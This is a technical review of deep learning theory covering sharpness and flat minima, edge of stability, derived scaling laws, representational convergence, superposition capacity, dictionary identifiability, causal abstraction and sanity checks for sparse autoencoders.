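A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights hardly raise the training loss, and at a sharp one if they raise it a lot. Zhang and Louis trace the idea that flat minima generalise better to work by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. The idea became prominent again when Keskar and colleagues found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and higher test error.

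Two causal explanations fit that finding. Large batches might produce sharp minima, and the sharpness might cause poor generalisation. Or large batches might produce sharp minima and also harm generalisation in some other way, in which case flattening the minimum would not help. Both would produce the same correlation, so training more networks with different batch sizes cannot distinguish them.

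Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by measuring how much information sharpness gives about the generalisation gap once one or two training choices are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, sharpness scored 0.054, the highest of any measure and slightly above the score for the true gap with five percentage points of noise added. This rules out the simplest version of the second explanation, in which one training choice explains everything, but not a joint effect of three or more choices. They describe their method as only a small step towards finding causes.

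A more basic difficulty is that sharpness can change even when the function a network computes does not. For example, a network with two positive weights might compute b·max(0, ax) and be trained to output 1 when x = 1. Its loss is (ab − 1)², so every pair of weights with ab = 1 fits perfectly, and all these pairs compute the same function. Their sharpness, measured as the largest curvature of the loss, is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 when a = b = 1 and about 200 when a = 10 and b = 0.1.

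Raw sharpness therefore cannot be the cause of good generalisation. Measuring changes relative to the size of each weight solves the problem in this example, because a 1% change to either weight has the same effect in both networks. Jiang and colleagues' best measure was relative in this way. Dziugaite and colleagues give a similar example for support vector machines, an older kind of linear classifier. A valid bound on the classifier's error grows with the norm of the learned weights, but multiplying the weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged.

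Experiments that deliberately change flatness are better evidence. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to have low loss even after the worst small change to its weights, and Zhang and Louis report that it typically improves accuracy. This favours the first explanation. However, as Jiang and colleagues point out, adding a measure to the training objective also changes optimisation in other ways, and nobody can switch off the optimiser's existing biases.

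### Sharpness settles near 2/η

The learning rate η directly affects sharpness. Along a direction in which the loss is ½λx², where λ is the curvature, a gradient step replaces x by (1 − ηλ)x. The steps shrink x only if λ is below 2/η, which is 200 for η = 0.01. With a curvature of 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x crosses the minimum but gets closer to it. With 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps x is more than a hundred times as far from the minimum as when it started.

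In 2021 Cohen and colleagues reported that when gradient descent uses the full training set, the largest curvature of the loss typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. The loss continues to fall, though unevenly, whereas the stability limit of 2/η suggests that training should either stay below the limit or blow up. This behaviour is called the edge of stability, and Simon and colleagues include it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

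The two-weight network shows how sharpness can stop rising. If r = ab − 1 is the current error, each gradient step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4η²r². When the minimum is slightly too sharp for the step size, the weights bounce across it and r grows. A larger r makes the two weights approach equality faster, and the minimum is flatter when they are closer to equal. The bouncing shrinks once the curvature is below 2/η. This example does not explain why sharpness rises towards that limit in real networks.

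The edge of stability also complicates the evidence about flatness. If training ends near the limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, a learning rate of 0.01 gives a sharpness of about 200 and a learning rate of 0.001 gives about 2,000, so measuring sharpness largely measures the learning rate. Among Jiang and colleagues' networks that differed only in learning rate, sharpness scored 0.762, and predicting that a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap scored 0.733, so sharpness added little to what the learning rate already predicted. The limit does not apply exactly to these networks, because they were trained on small batches with three different optimisers.

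### Scaling laws and attempts to derive them

The most useful regularity concerns test loss. For a language model trained on P tokens, with enough parameters and computing power that only data limits it, the loss is approximately

L(P) = E + A·P^(−α)

where E is the loss that no amount of data would remove, and A and α are constants. To include the number of parameters N, engineers commonly add a term of the same form, B·N^(−b). They fit the constants to small training runs and use the formula to decide how large a model to train and on how much data.

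The exponent α determines how quickly a model improves with more data. Theorists can calculate α from the kernel for networks with fixed features, but not for language models, which learn their features.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate α from two properties of the text. One is how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the reader sees more of the preceding text. The other is how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. The argument has four steps:

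1. After n preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty about the next token exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−γ).
2. The correlation between tokens n places apart is proportional to n^(−β).
3. Estimating a correlation from P tokens involves random error proportional to P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance, or horizon, proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
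4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, its excess loss is the uncertainty that remains at that distance. Substituting the horizon for n gives P^(−γ/(2β)), so α = γ/(2β).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted α | Extra data needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by language models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 42 times |
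| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 136 times |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on different amounts of this text, and the measured loss curves agreed with the predicted exponents. The loss curves for short and long contexts also fell approximately on a single curve after rescaling, as the theory predicts. This agreement is much stronger evidence than a fitted curve would be, because they did not adjust either exponent to match the scaling curve.

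However, the stated error in the prediction for WikiText is large enough that halving the excess loss could take anywhere from about 65 to 390 times as much data. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because there are too many possible contexts to count directly. The prediction therefore requires training at least one good model first, although very different kinds of model gave consistent values of γ. The tests reached horizons of only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest current models train on trillions of tokens and use contexts of more than 100,000. The theory does not cover the exponent for model size.

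Cagnetta and colleagues cite two other explanations for power laws. In one, a model learns many separate skills, some needed far more often than others. In the other, the power law comes from superposition. Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law scaling even for random walks on graphs, where the data contain no obvious power law. Since many mechanisms produce the same shape of curve, the shape alone is poor evidence for any of them. Predicting the exponent from measurements of the text is a harder test of a theory.

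A fitted curve is enough for interpolation, such as estimating the loss at 5 billion tokens from runs at 1 billion and 10 billion, and for planning a somewhat larger run, provided that nothing important changes in between. But it doesn't show when the pattern will end.

A derivation can show where a fitted law should stop holding. Cagnetta and colleagues' derivation implies that the power law should fail when the horizon reaches the model's context length. The horizon grows as P^0.57, where P is the amount of training data. If a model trained on TinyStories has a horizon of 30 tokens and a context of 128, the horizon will reach 128 after about 13 times as much data, and beyond that point more data will help less than the fitted curve predicts. They also expect the formula to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which do not learn quickly enough within the horizon. The calculation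 behind the 2/η limit shows that it is specific to plain gradient descent, so an engineer who switches optimiser should not expect the same number.

### Whether different networks learn similar representations

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if one trains on images and another on text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, because the networks would be converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

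The activations of two networks may have different dimensions, so researchers compare how each network arranges the same set of inputs. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure. For each captioned image, it finds the ten most similar images according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model. The score is the average fraction that the two lists share. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs.

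Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size inflates some of these scores. With 1,024 inputs and thousands of dimensions, even unrelated activations have a CKA well above zero, and this chance level rises with width. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance. Both effects would make bigger networks seem to converge even if their representations were unrelated.

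To correct the score, they repeatedly shuffle the captions so that captions and images no longer match, and recompute the score each time. They then set the zero point at a level that the shuffled scores rarely exceed, usually the 95th percentile. If the raw score is 0.40 and this level is 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. The corrected CKA correlation is still positive, and they present their result as a lack of evidence for global convergence rather than a disproof.

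Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction itself may have removed the global trend. The chance level of the best match over all layers depends on the effective dimension of the activations, which differs between models. For the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this drop from each model's activations without comparing any two models. When they instead compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last, the trend in corrected CKA kept its original direction. Global convergence is therefore still an open question.

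Nearest-neighbour overlap also depends on how many inputs and neighbours the test uses. Koepke and colleagues found that it collapses on larger sets of inputs. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the comparison becoming much finer, since ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but only the closest 0.01% of 100,000. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

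High similarity between networks need not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture.

Researchers can't test the hypothesis until they define "the same representation", as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues. If two representations count as the same whenever a linear map turns one into the other, the test can be trivial, because such a map almost always exists with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 dimensions. If all distances have to match exactly, networks of different widths trained on different objectives will generally fail. Nearest-neighbour overlap is between these extremes, but *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that it differs from CKA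 in what it compares as well as in scale. Stretching large distances more than small ones can lower CKA without changing any neighbours. Two networks could therefore agree on every neighbour without using the same features, so researchers have to test for shared features separately, by comparing learned dictionaries across training runs.

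## Theorems about features, circuits and explanations

Comparing two networks' dictionaries reveals shared features only if each dictionary has recovered the features its network uses. Whether a dictionary can recover them depends on the four assumptions about features and circuits described earlier, which Simon and colleagues call linear representability (features are directions), locality, sparsity and compositionality.

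Theorists have proved many results that take these assumptions as given, but few that derive them from training or data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews one partial derivation of linear representability, by Arora and colleagues (2018). Under a statistical model of how people produce text, the vector for an ambiguous word such as "spring" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its separate meanings. The result applies to word vectors, not to the activations deep inside a language model.

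Locality depends partly on the choice of coordinates. Suppose one neuron responds only to French and another only to program code. Rotating their activations by 45° and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged, but both neurons now respond to both features. The rotation would change the output if the layer applied a nonlinear operation to each neuron separately, so in such layers there is more reason to treat individual neurons as the natural parts. Even in these layers, Lecomte and colleagues found that random starting weights can lead one neuron to represent several features when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens in language models.

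### Three features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) studies a small network that compresses N features into d dimensions and then recovers them. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ and, on a given input, a strength fᵢ. The activation is the sum h = Σfᵢwᵢ, and the network estimates fᵢ as ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ). Training adjusts the directions wᵢ and biases bᵢ to minimise the squared difference between the estimated and true strengths.

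The simplest interesting case has three features in a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120° to one another and no biases. The dot product of any two directions is −1/2. If strengths are never negative, the readings are:

| Active features | wᵢ·h for features 1, 2 and 3 | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 at strength 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
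| Feature 1 at strength 1, feature 2 at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at strength 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reading is exact when only one feature is active, because the ReLU removes the negative interference. When two are active at strength 1, both readings are 0.5, and a weak feature's reading can be zero when a strong one is also active. A better decoder could still recover both strengths exactly, since every point of the plane lies in only one of the wedges between neighbouring directions. But three equally active features give the same activation as none, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

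Sharing dimensions reduces error if such collisions are rare. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p, always at strength 1. The expected squared error of the triangle is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing two features perfectly and always guessing the average for the third gives an expected error of p − p². The triangle is better if p is below 1/3, and at p = 0.01 its error is about 65 times smaller.

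When Elhage and colleagues trained such networks, some features had their own dimension, others shared dimensions, arranged in pairs, triangles and pentagons, and the rest were not represented. For a related model, Scherlis and colleagues proved that sharing is optimal for features of intermediate importance if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values, and is 3 for a normal distribution. A feature that is 1 or −1 with probability p/2 each, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so the threshold is again p = 1/3.

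In the triangle, the best linear readout explains only two thirds of each feature's variance, however small p is, while the ReLU readout explains 99.5% at p = 0.01. Poor performance by a linear probe is therefore not good evidence that a feature is absent.

These results show that sparse features make superposition worthwhile, but not that a particular language model uses it. To show that it does, a researcher would have to count more recoverable features than there are dimensions. The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary does not give this count, because the researcher chooses it before training.

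### How many features a layer can store

In a space with a large number of dimensions d, random directions are nearly perpendicular, with overlaps of around 1/√d. If k features are active at once, the reading of each feature picks up a small disturbance from every other active feature. These disturbances mostly cancel, so their sum typically grows like √k. In the worst case they all have the same sign, and the sum grows like k.

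Garg and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, bounded the number of dimensions that one fixed linear readout needs to recover all N features to within an error ε, whichever k of them are active. About k² log N/ε² dimensions are enough. At least about (k²/log k)·log(N/k) are necessary, even with the best possible feature directions and readout, if ε is below one half and k is at most about log N. The number of stored features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the dimensions needed.

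This quadratic requirement disappears if the readout may fail on rare inputs. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that about k log N dimensions are enough to recover a given set of active features with high probability. Suppose a million features have random directions, 20 of them are active at strength 1, and the allowed error is 0.25. By a rough calculation, making the largest overlap small enough to stay within that error on every possible input takes about 350,000 dimensions. Getting all million readings right with 99% probability on a given input takes about 12,000.

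Rare failures may be acceptable for ordinary text, but an attacker can search for combinations of features whose interference adds up. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed.

A nonlinear readout also avoids the quadratic cost. In work on compressed sensing, Candès and colleagues showed in 2006 that solving an optimisation problem for each input can recover every combination of k features exactly from about k log(N/k) dimensions, provided the directions meet certain conditions, which suitable random directions do. But a network stores features so that later layers can use them, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue, without testing it, that one layer may be unable to use features that take an iterative procedure to extract.

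### How many features a layer can compute

Compositionality requires a network to compute new features from the ones it stores. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a layer that computes the AND of every pair of N yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active at once. The obvious method uses one neuron for each pair. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise, so 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues' construction shares neurons between pairs:

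1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires only if at least two of its features are active.
2. To read the AND of a pair, average the neurons connected to both features.
3. If both are active, all of these neurons fire. Otherwise, a few may fire because of other active features, but averaging keeps the error small.

The number of neurons this takes grows only like (log N)⁸/ε². If the inputs are in superposition, it grows like √N/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives the weaker figure of N^(2/3) for this case.

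These savings appear only for very large N. With a million features, Shi and colleagues put (log₂N)⁸ at about 25 billion. For ε = 0.25, dividing by ε² gives about 400 billion neurons, compared with 500 billion pairs of features. Ignoring the unknown constants, the construction would save very little at this size.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes all the ANDs linearly readable. A probe that detects "in French and about food" in some layer may therefore be reading a combination that training did not produce. Showing that the model uses the combination requires an intervention.

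High probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that later layers can use a feature either. A probe can perfectly separate inputs that have a feature from those that don't, but by a tiny margin. Hänni and colleagues construct two such features for which no single further layer makes their AND separable. Features can be combined if each probe's reading stays close to 0 or 1 on every input. A network of width d can then imitate sparse logical circuits of width about d^1.5 on nearly all inputs, by alternating layers that compute with layers that round the readings back towards 0 and 1.

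Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to prove an upper limit on how much a network of a given size can compute. Suppose the task is to output M particular ANDs in a specified order. An architecture that can produce any of the M! possible orders needs a different parameter setting for each, so it needs at least log₂(M!) bits of parameters, or roughly M log₂M. A square layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and 8-bit parameters has 134 million bits, which is enough for at most about 6.3 million outputs.

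In general, a fixed number of layers of width d can compute at most about d²/log d features in this sense, although a layer of that width can store exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that nearly reach this limit when at most two inputs are active.

The limit applies to architectures that must be able to perform every task in the family. A single task with a regular structure can need far fewer neurons, so Hänni and colleagues' construction for all pairs does not contradict the limit. Nobody has shown which case better describes a language model.

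It is also unclear when training finds shared computation. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which a network with 50 hidden neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. In 2025 Braun and colleagues found that this network beat the best one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the target outputs had accidentally mixed the inputs, and that the advantage vanished without this mixing. On the clean task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that training on squared error produced a network that handled half the inputs and ignored the others. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, produced a real shared code in which each input used five to seven neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a network on the pairwise-AND task and found that every neuron contributed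 to every output, unlike in Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction.

### When a sparse dictionary has only one answer

The storage theorems assume that whoever reads the activations knows the feature directions. An interpretability researcher has to find them from the activations alone, which is impossible without further assumptions. If D is the matrix of directions and f the list of strengths, then Df = (DA)(A⁻¹f) for any invertible matrix A, so the dictionary DA fits the activations exactly as well as D.

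Sparsity usually breaks this tie, because mixing sparse strengths tends to make them less sparse. In 2006 Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved that the dictionary is unique, up to the order, sign and scale of its entries, under certain conditions. The main ones are that each example uses k features, that any 2k directions are linearly independent, and that the data contain more than k examples of every combination of k features, without coincidences among their strengths. With 10,000 features and k = 20, there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ combinations, so no dataset could meet the last condition. Later theorems need far fewer examples, but typically assume that the active features are chosen roughly at random.

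In language, however, some features imply others. Suppose a network represents a cat as a and a dog as a + g, where a is the direction for animals and g the direction for what is special about dogs. The true dictionary, {a, g}, uses one entry for a cat and two for a dog. The dictionary {a, a + g} also reconstructs both perfectly, but uses only one entry for each. A sparse autoencoder's training objective therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "animal" entry is inactive for dogs. Researchers call this absorption.

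| Condition | Do language-model activations meet it? |
|---|---|
| Each feature is a single direction | Apparently for many concepts, but days, months and years form circles in two dimensions |
| Few features are active at once | Unknown, because counting active features requires the right dictionary |
| Features occur in varied combinations | Not for nested concepts, such as dogs and animals |
| Small sets of directions are independent | Unknown, because the directions are unknown |

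The circles may not be a counterexample, because squeezing correlated one-dimensional features into a layer can also produce a circle. But nobody has shown that the activations of a whole language model satisfy any of the four conditions.

Results about sparse autoencoders are also discouraging. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues in which the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. Shi and colleagues add that one well-known identifiability theorem requires the number of features to equal the number of dimensions, which rules out superposition.

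One way to restore uniqueness is to assume access to pairs of inputs that differ in only a few concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between the two activations in each pair. In the example above, changing "dog" to "cat" in a sentence changes the activation by −g, with no contribution from a. If the pairs are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that change, up to order and scale. However, it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

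Choosing the inputs can also help. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu proved in 2026 that if a function is a sum of functions that each depend on the input along one direction, one can recover those directions by choosing inputs and observing noisy outputs. This works even when there are more directions than input dimensions, but language models aren't known to have such a simple form.

### Causal abstraction

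Even a correct dictionary would describe what a network represents but not how it computes. Simon and colleagues note that mechanistic interpretability has no shared definition of a mechanistic description, and point to causal abstraction, a proposal by Geiger and colleagues (2025). An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

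The usual test is an interchange intervention. Suppose the algorithm takes three nonzero numbers a, b and c, computes the product p = ab, and returns p + c. The test works as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on a base input (1, 2, 3), which gives p = 2 and an output of 5.
2. Run it on a source input (4, 5, 6), which gives p = 20.
3. Put the source value of p into the base run, so that the output becomes 20 + 3 = 23.
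4. In the network, copy whatever part of the activations matches p from the source run to the base run, and check whether the output is also 23.

The researcher supplies an alignment map, which specifies how the activations correspond to the algorithm's variables. If the outputs agree for all pairs of inputs, the network implements the algorithm under that map.

In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that this criterion rules out almost nothing if the researcher may choose any invertible map. Under fairly mild assumptions, mainly that each layer still distinguishes all the inputs, some such map aligns almost any network with almost any algorithm. They also aligned language models with random weights to an algorithm for the task about Anna and Paul, with 100% accuracy, although such models cannot do the task.

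Suppose, for example, that the network's first layer copies a, b and c, and later layers compute ab + c. The researcher's map relabels the copied numbers as (ab, a, c), which loses nothing because b = ab/a. The base input (1, 2, 3) becomes (2, 1, 3). Replacing the first number with 20 gives (20, 1, 3), which translates back to a = 1, b = 20 and c = 3. The later layers then output 1 × 20 + 3 = 23, as the algorithm predicts. The first layer therefore passes the test for having computed the product, although it only copied the inputs and the multiplication took place in the researcher's map.

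The standard remedy is to allow only linear maps, as Geiger and colleagues did in their earlier method for finding alignments. No linear map turns a and b into their product, so the copying layer now fails the test. But this assumes that the network represents its variables linearly, so passing the test cannot independently confirm that assumption. Some trivial alignments also still pass. If the algorithm computed a + b instead of ab, a rotation of the copied inputs would pass the test, because the sum is a linear function of them.

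Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an explicit assumption about how networks encode information, and that there is no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. The compact proofs approach is one attempt to penalise complexity. It scores an explanation by how much it shortens a proof about the model's behaviour.

### Circuits that are neither unique nor easy to find

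Restricting the map does not make an explanation unique. Consider a network with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

Its output, h₁ − 2h₂, is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. On one account, h₁ counts the active inputs and h₂ detects when both are active. On another, h₁ only registers that at least one input is active.

Copying h₁ from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to −1. The counting account predicts this change, while the other account predicts none. But if the researcher records only whether the output is above one half, both accounts pass this test and every other test that swaps a hidden unit. So whether the explanation is unique depends on what the researcher measures.

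The choice of circuit can be just as ambiguous. If two units do the same job and either is enough, there are two equally small circuits, and ablating either unit alone does not change the output.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for such ambiguities systematically by enumerating possible explanations of tiny networks trained on logical functions. They found many circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several interpretations of the same circuit. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms fitted, and the same algorithm fitted in several places. Larger networks have more parts and therefore more possible explanations, so there is little reason to expect their explanations to be unique.

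One response is to claim less. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the quantity they want to estimate, the interventions they allow, and the explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. In the example above, a researcher who records only yes-or-no outputs would report both accounts, and one who records exact outputs could rule out the second. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict or control the network.

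Training might supply the missing assumption. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that gradient descent selects circuits roughly as evolution selects organisms, and concludes that the main unsolved problem is deciding where one circuit ends and another begins. As a partial answer, it proposes looking for parts that training selects together. This could distinguish two circuits that behave identically in the finished network, but there is no theorem yet about when it would.

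Even with an agreed definition of a circuit, finding the right one may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of the search, such as finding the smallest part of a network that reproduces its output, are NP-hard or harder for multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks). This means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Many versions remain hard even when certain properties of the network or circuit are small, or when an approximate answer is enough.

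They also showed that some weaker goals are achievable, such as finding a circuit that works on a given input and contains at least one part that it needs to work. A researcher can do this by removing parts one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last part. For the earlier example of 144 attention heads, this takes at most 144 checks instead of a search through every subset. But the resulting circuit may be much larger than the smallest one that works, and removing parts in a different order may produce a different circuit.

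Hardness results of this kind concern the worst network of each size. Training might produce networks whose circuits are easier to find, for example because different computations use separate parts. A strong form of this locality would avoid the problem, but theorists have not shown that ordinary training produces it.

### A definition based on symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, propose to settle in advance what an explanation has to preserve. They define interpretability relative to a particular user, and hypothesise that four conditions are enough:

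- Inference equivariance: the user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and then predicting gives the same result as running the model and then translating its output.
- Information invariance: a much smaller summary of the input keeps everything relevant to the output.
- Concept-closure invariance: translation preserves meaning, so that "black" and "noir" pick out the same objects.
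- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class that the user can reason about, such as linear models.

Most earlier definitions of interpretability include only the first condition. Barbiero and colleagues argue that this condition is necessary but insufficient, partly because checking it directly is infeasible. A 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible values, and the user would have to predict the output for each. If ten yes-or-no concepts summarise everything relevant, as the second condition allows, the user has only 1,024 cases to check. A user might also predict every output correctly without understanding anything about how the model produces it.

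These conditions turn some of the missing assumptions into explicit requirements. Structural invariance, for example, includes a limit on the model's complexity in the definition, but Sutter and colleagues' result concerns the translation. The map that computes ab in the example above labels every input with its true product, so it preserves meaning in the sense of the third condition. To exclude it, a researcher would also have to limit the complexity of the translation.

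The definition is easier to apply to models built to satisfy it than to existing language models. For an existing model, someone has to find the small summary and show that it matches the user's concepts, which raises the same identifiability problem as a sparse dictionary. Barbiero and colleagues' claim that the four conditions are sufficient is a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

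## Experiments on whether interpretability findings hold up

No theorem guarantees that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a language model finds the features the model uses, but researchers can test a finding by repeating the experiment under different conditions. The finding should hold when they rerun the tool that produced it with a new random seed, and it should disappear when they replace the model's weights with random numbers. A finding meant for monitoring should also hold on unfamiliar text.

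### Dictionaries from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before the first training step. In others, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output. As a control, they also gave the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, drawn afresh each time the token appeared.

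They scored 100 entries from each SAE by automated interpretability. A language model reads texts on which an entry is active and describes what they have in common. It then has to use the description to tell correctly marked words from wrongly marked ones in other texts. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the larger models, entries from trained and random networks had similar scores, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues that these scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues had likewise found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

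A random network can produce interpretable entries because it passes on structure already in its input. If a token's embedding is a sparse sum of features, Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, a sparse sum of the same features in new directions. An SAE can therefore recover properties of the text from an untrained network. One entry from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes.

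Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, but in random models most entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had entries that were active on varied words and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues' result is about the average score, which can be high even when an SAE has found only individual words, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

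### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE's decoder holds the direction of each dictionary entry, and its encoder determines when each entry is active. They fixed either the decoder or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let the directions change during training but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or above.

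The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with 73,728 dictionary entries. The number of entries active at once differs between the rows below:

| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of a probe using one entry | 0.70 | within 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
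| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The editing test might try to make the model output that Paris is in Japan without changing its output that Parisians speak French. The fully trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88.

The probing result is the most damaging, because entirely random directions did as well as learned ones. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will match a concept by chance. But the version that did best overall is much less random than it sounds, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37°. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions to any given target typically has a similarity of only about 0.1 with it, and turning by 37° can raise this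 to about 0.68. These SAEs could therefore learn a good deal, and the fully random ones were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these three, BatchTopK, matched 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps exactly 20 entries active on every input, found 99.9% of the features. The data therefore contained enough information to recover the dictionary, even though the other designs did not recover it.

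In a more realistic test, some features were much rarer than others. TopK found 43% of all the features and the other three designs found 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the features they found were common. This matters for safety work, where the features of most interest may be rare.

Like Heap and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They suggest that new designs should have to beat the random baselines by a wide margin.

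### Changing the seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, so two runs on the same activations can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across random seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models, two datasets and several SAE designs.

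Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* had described learned features as "largely universal between different models". That claim is hard to extend to large dictionaries if most entries do not recur even in a second SAE trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as a complete list of the features a model uses.

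TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than an older design did, even at the same sparsity, yet they recovered the most features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Agreement between seeds is therefore a poor test of whether the features are right, since a method could return the same wrong dictionary every time.

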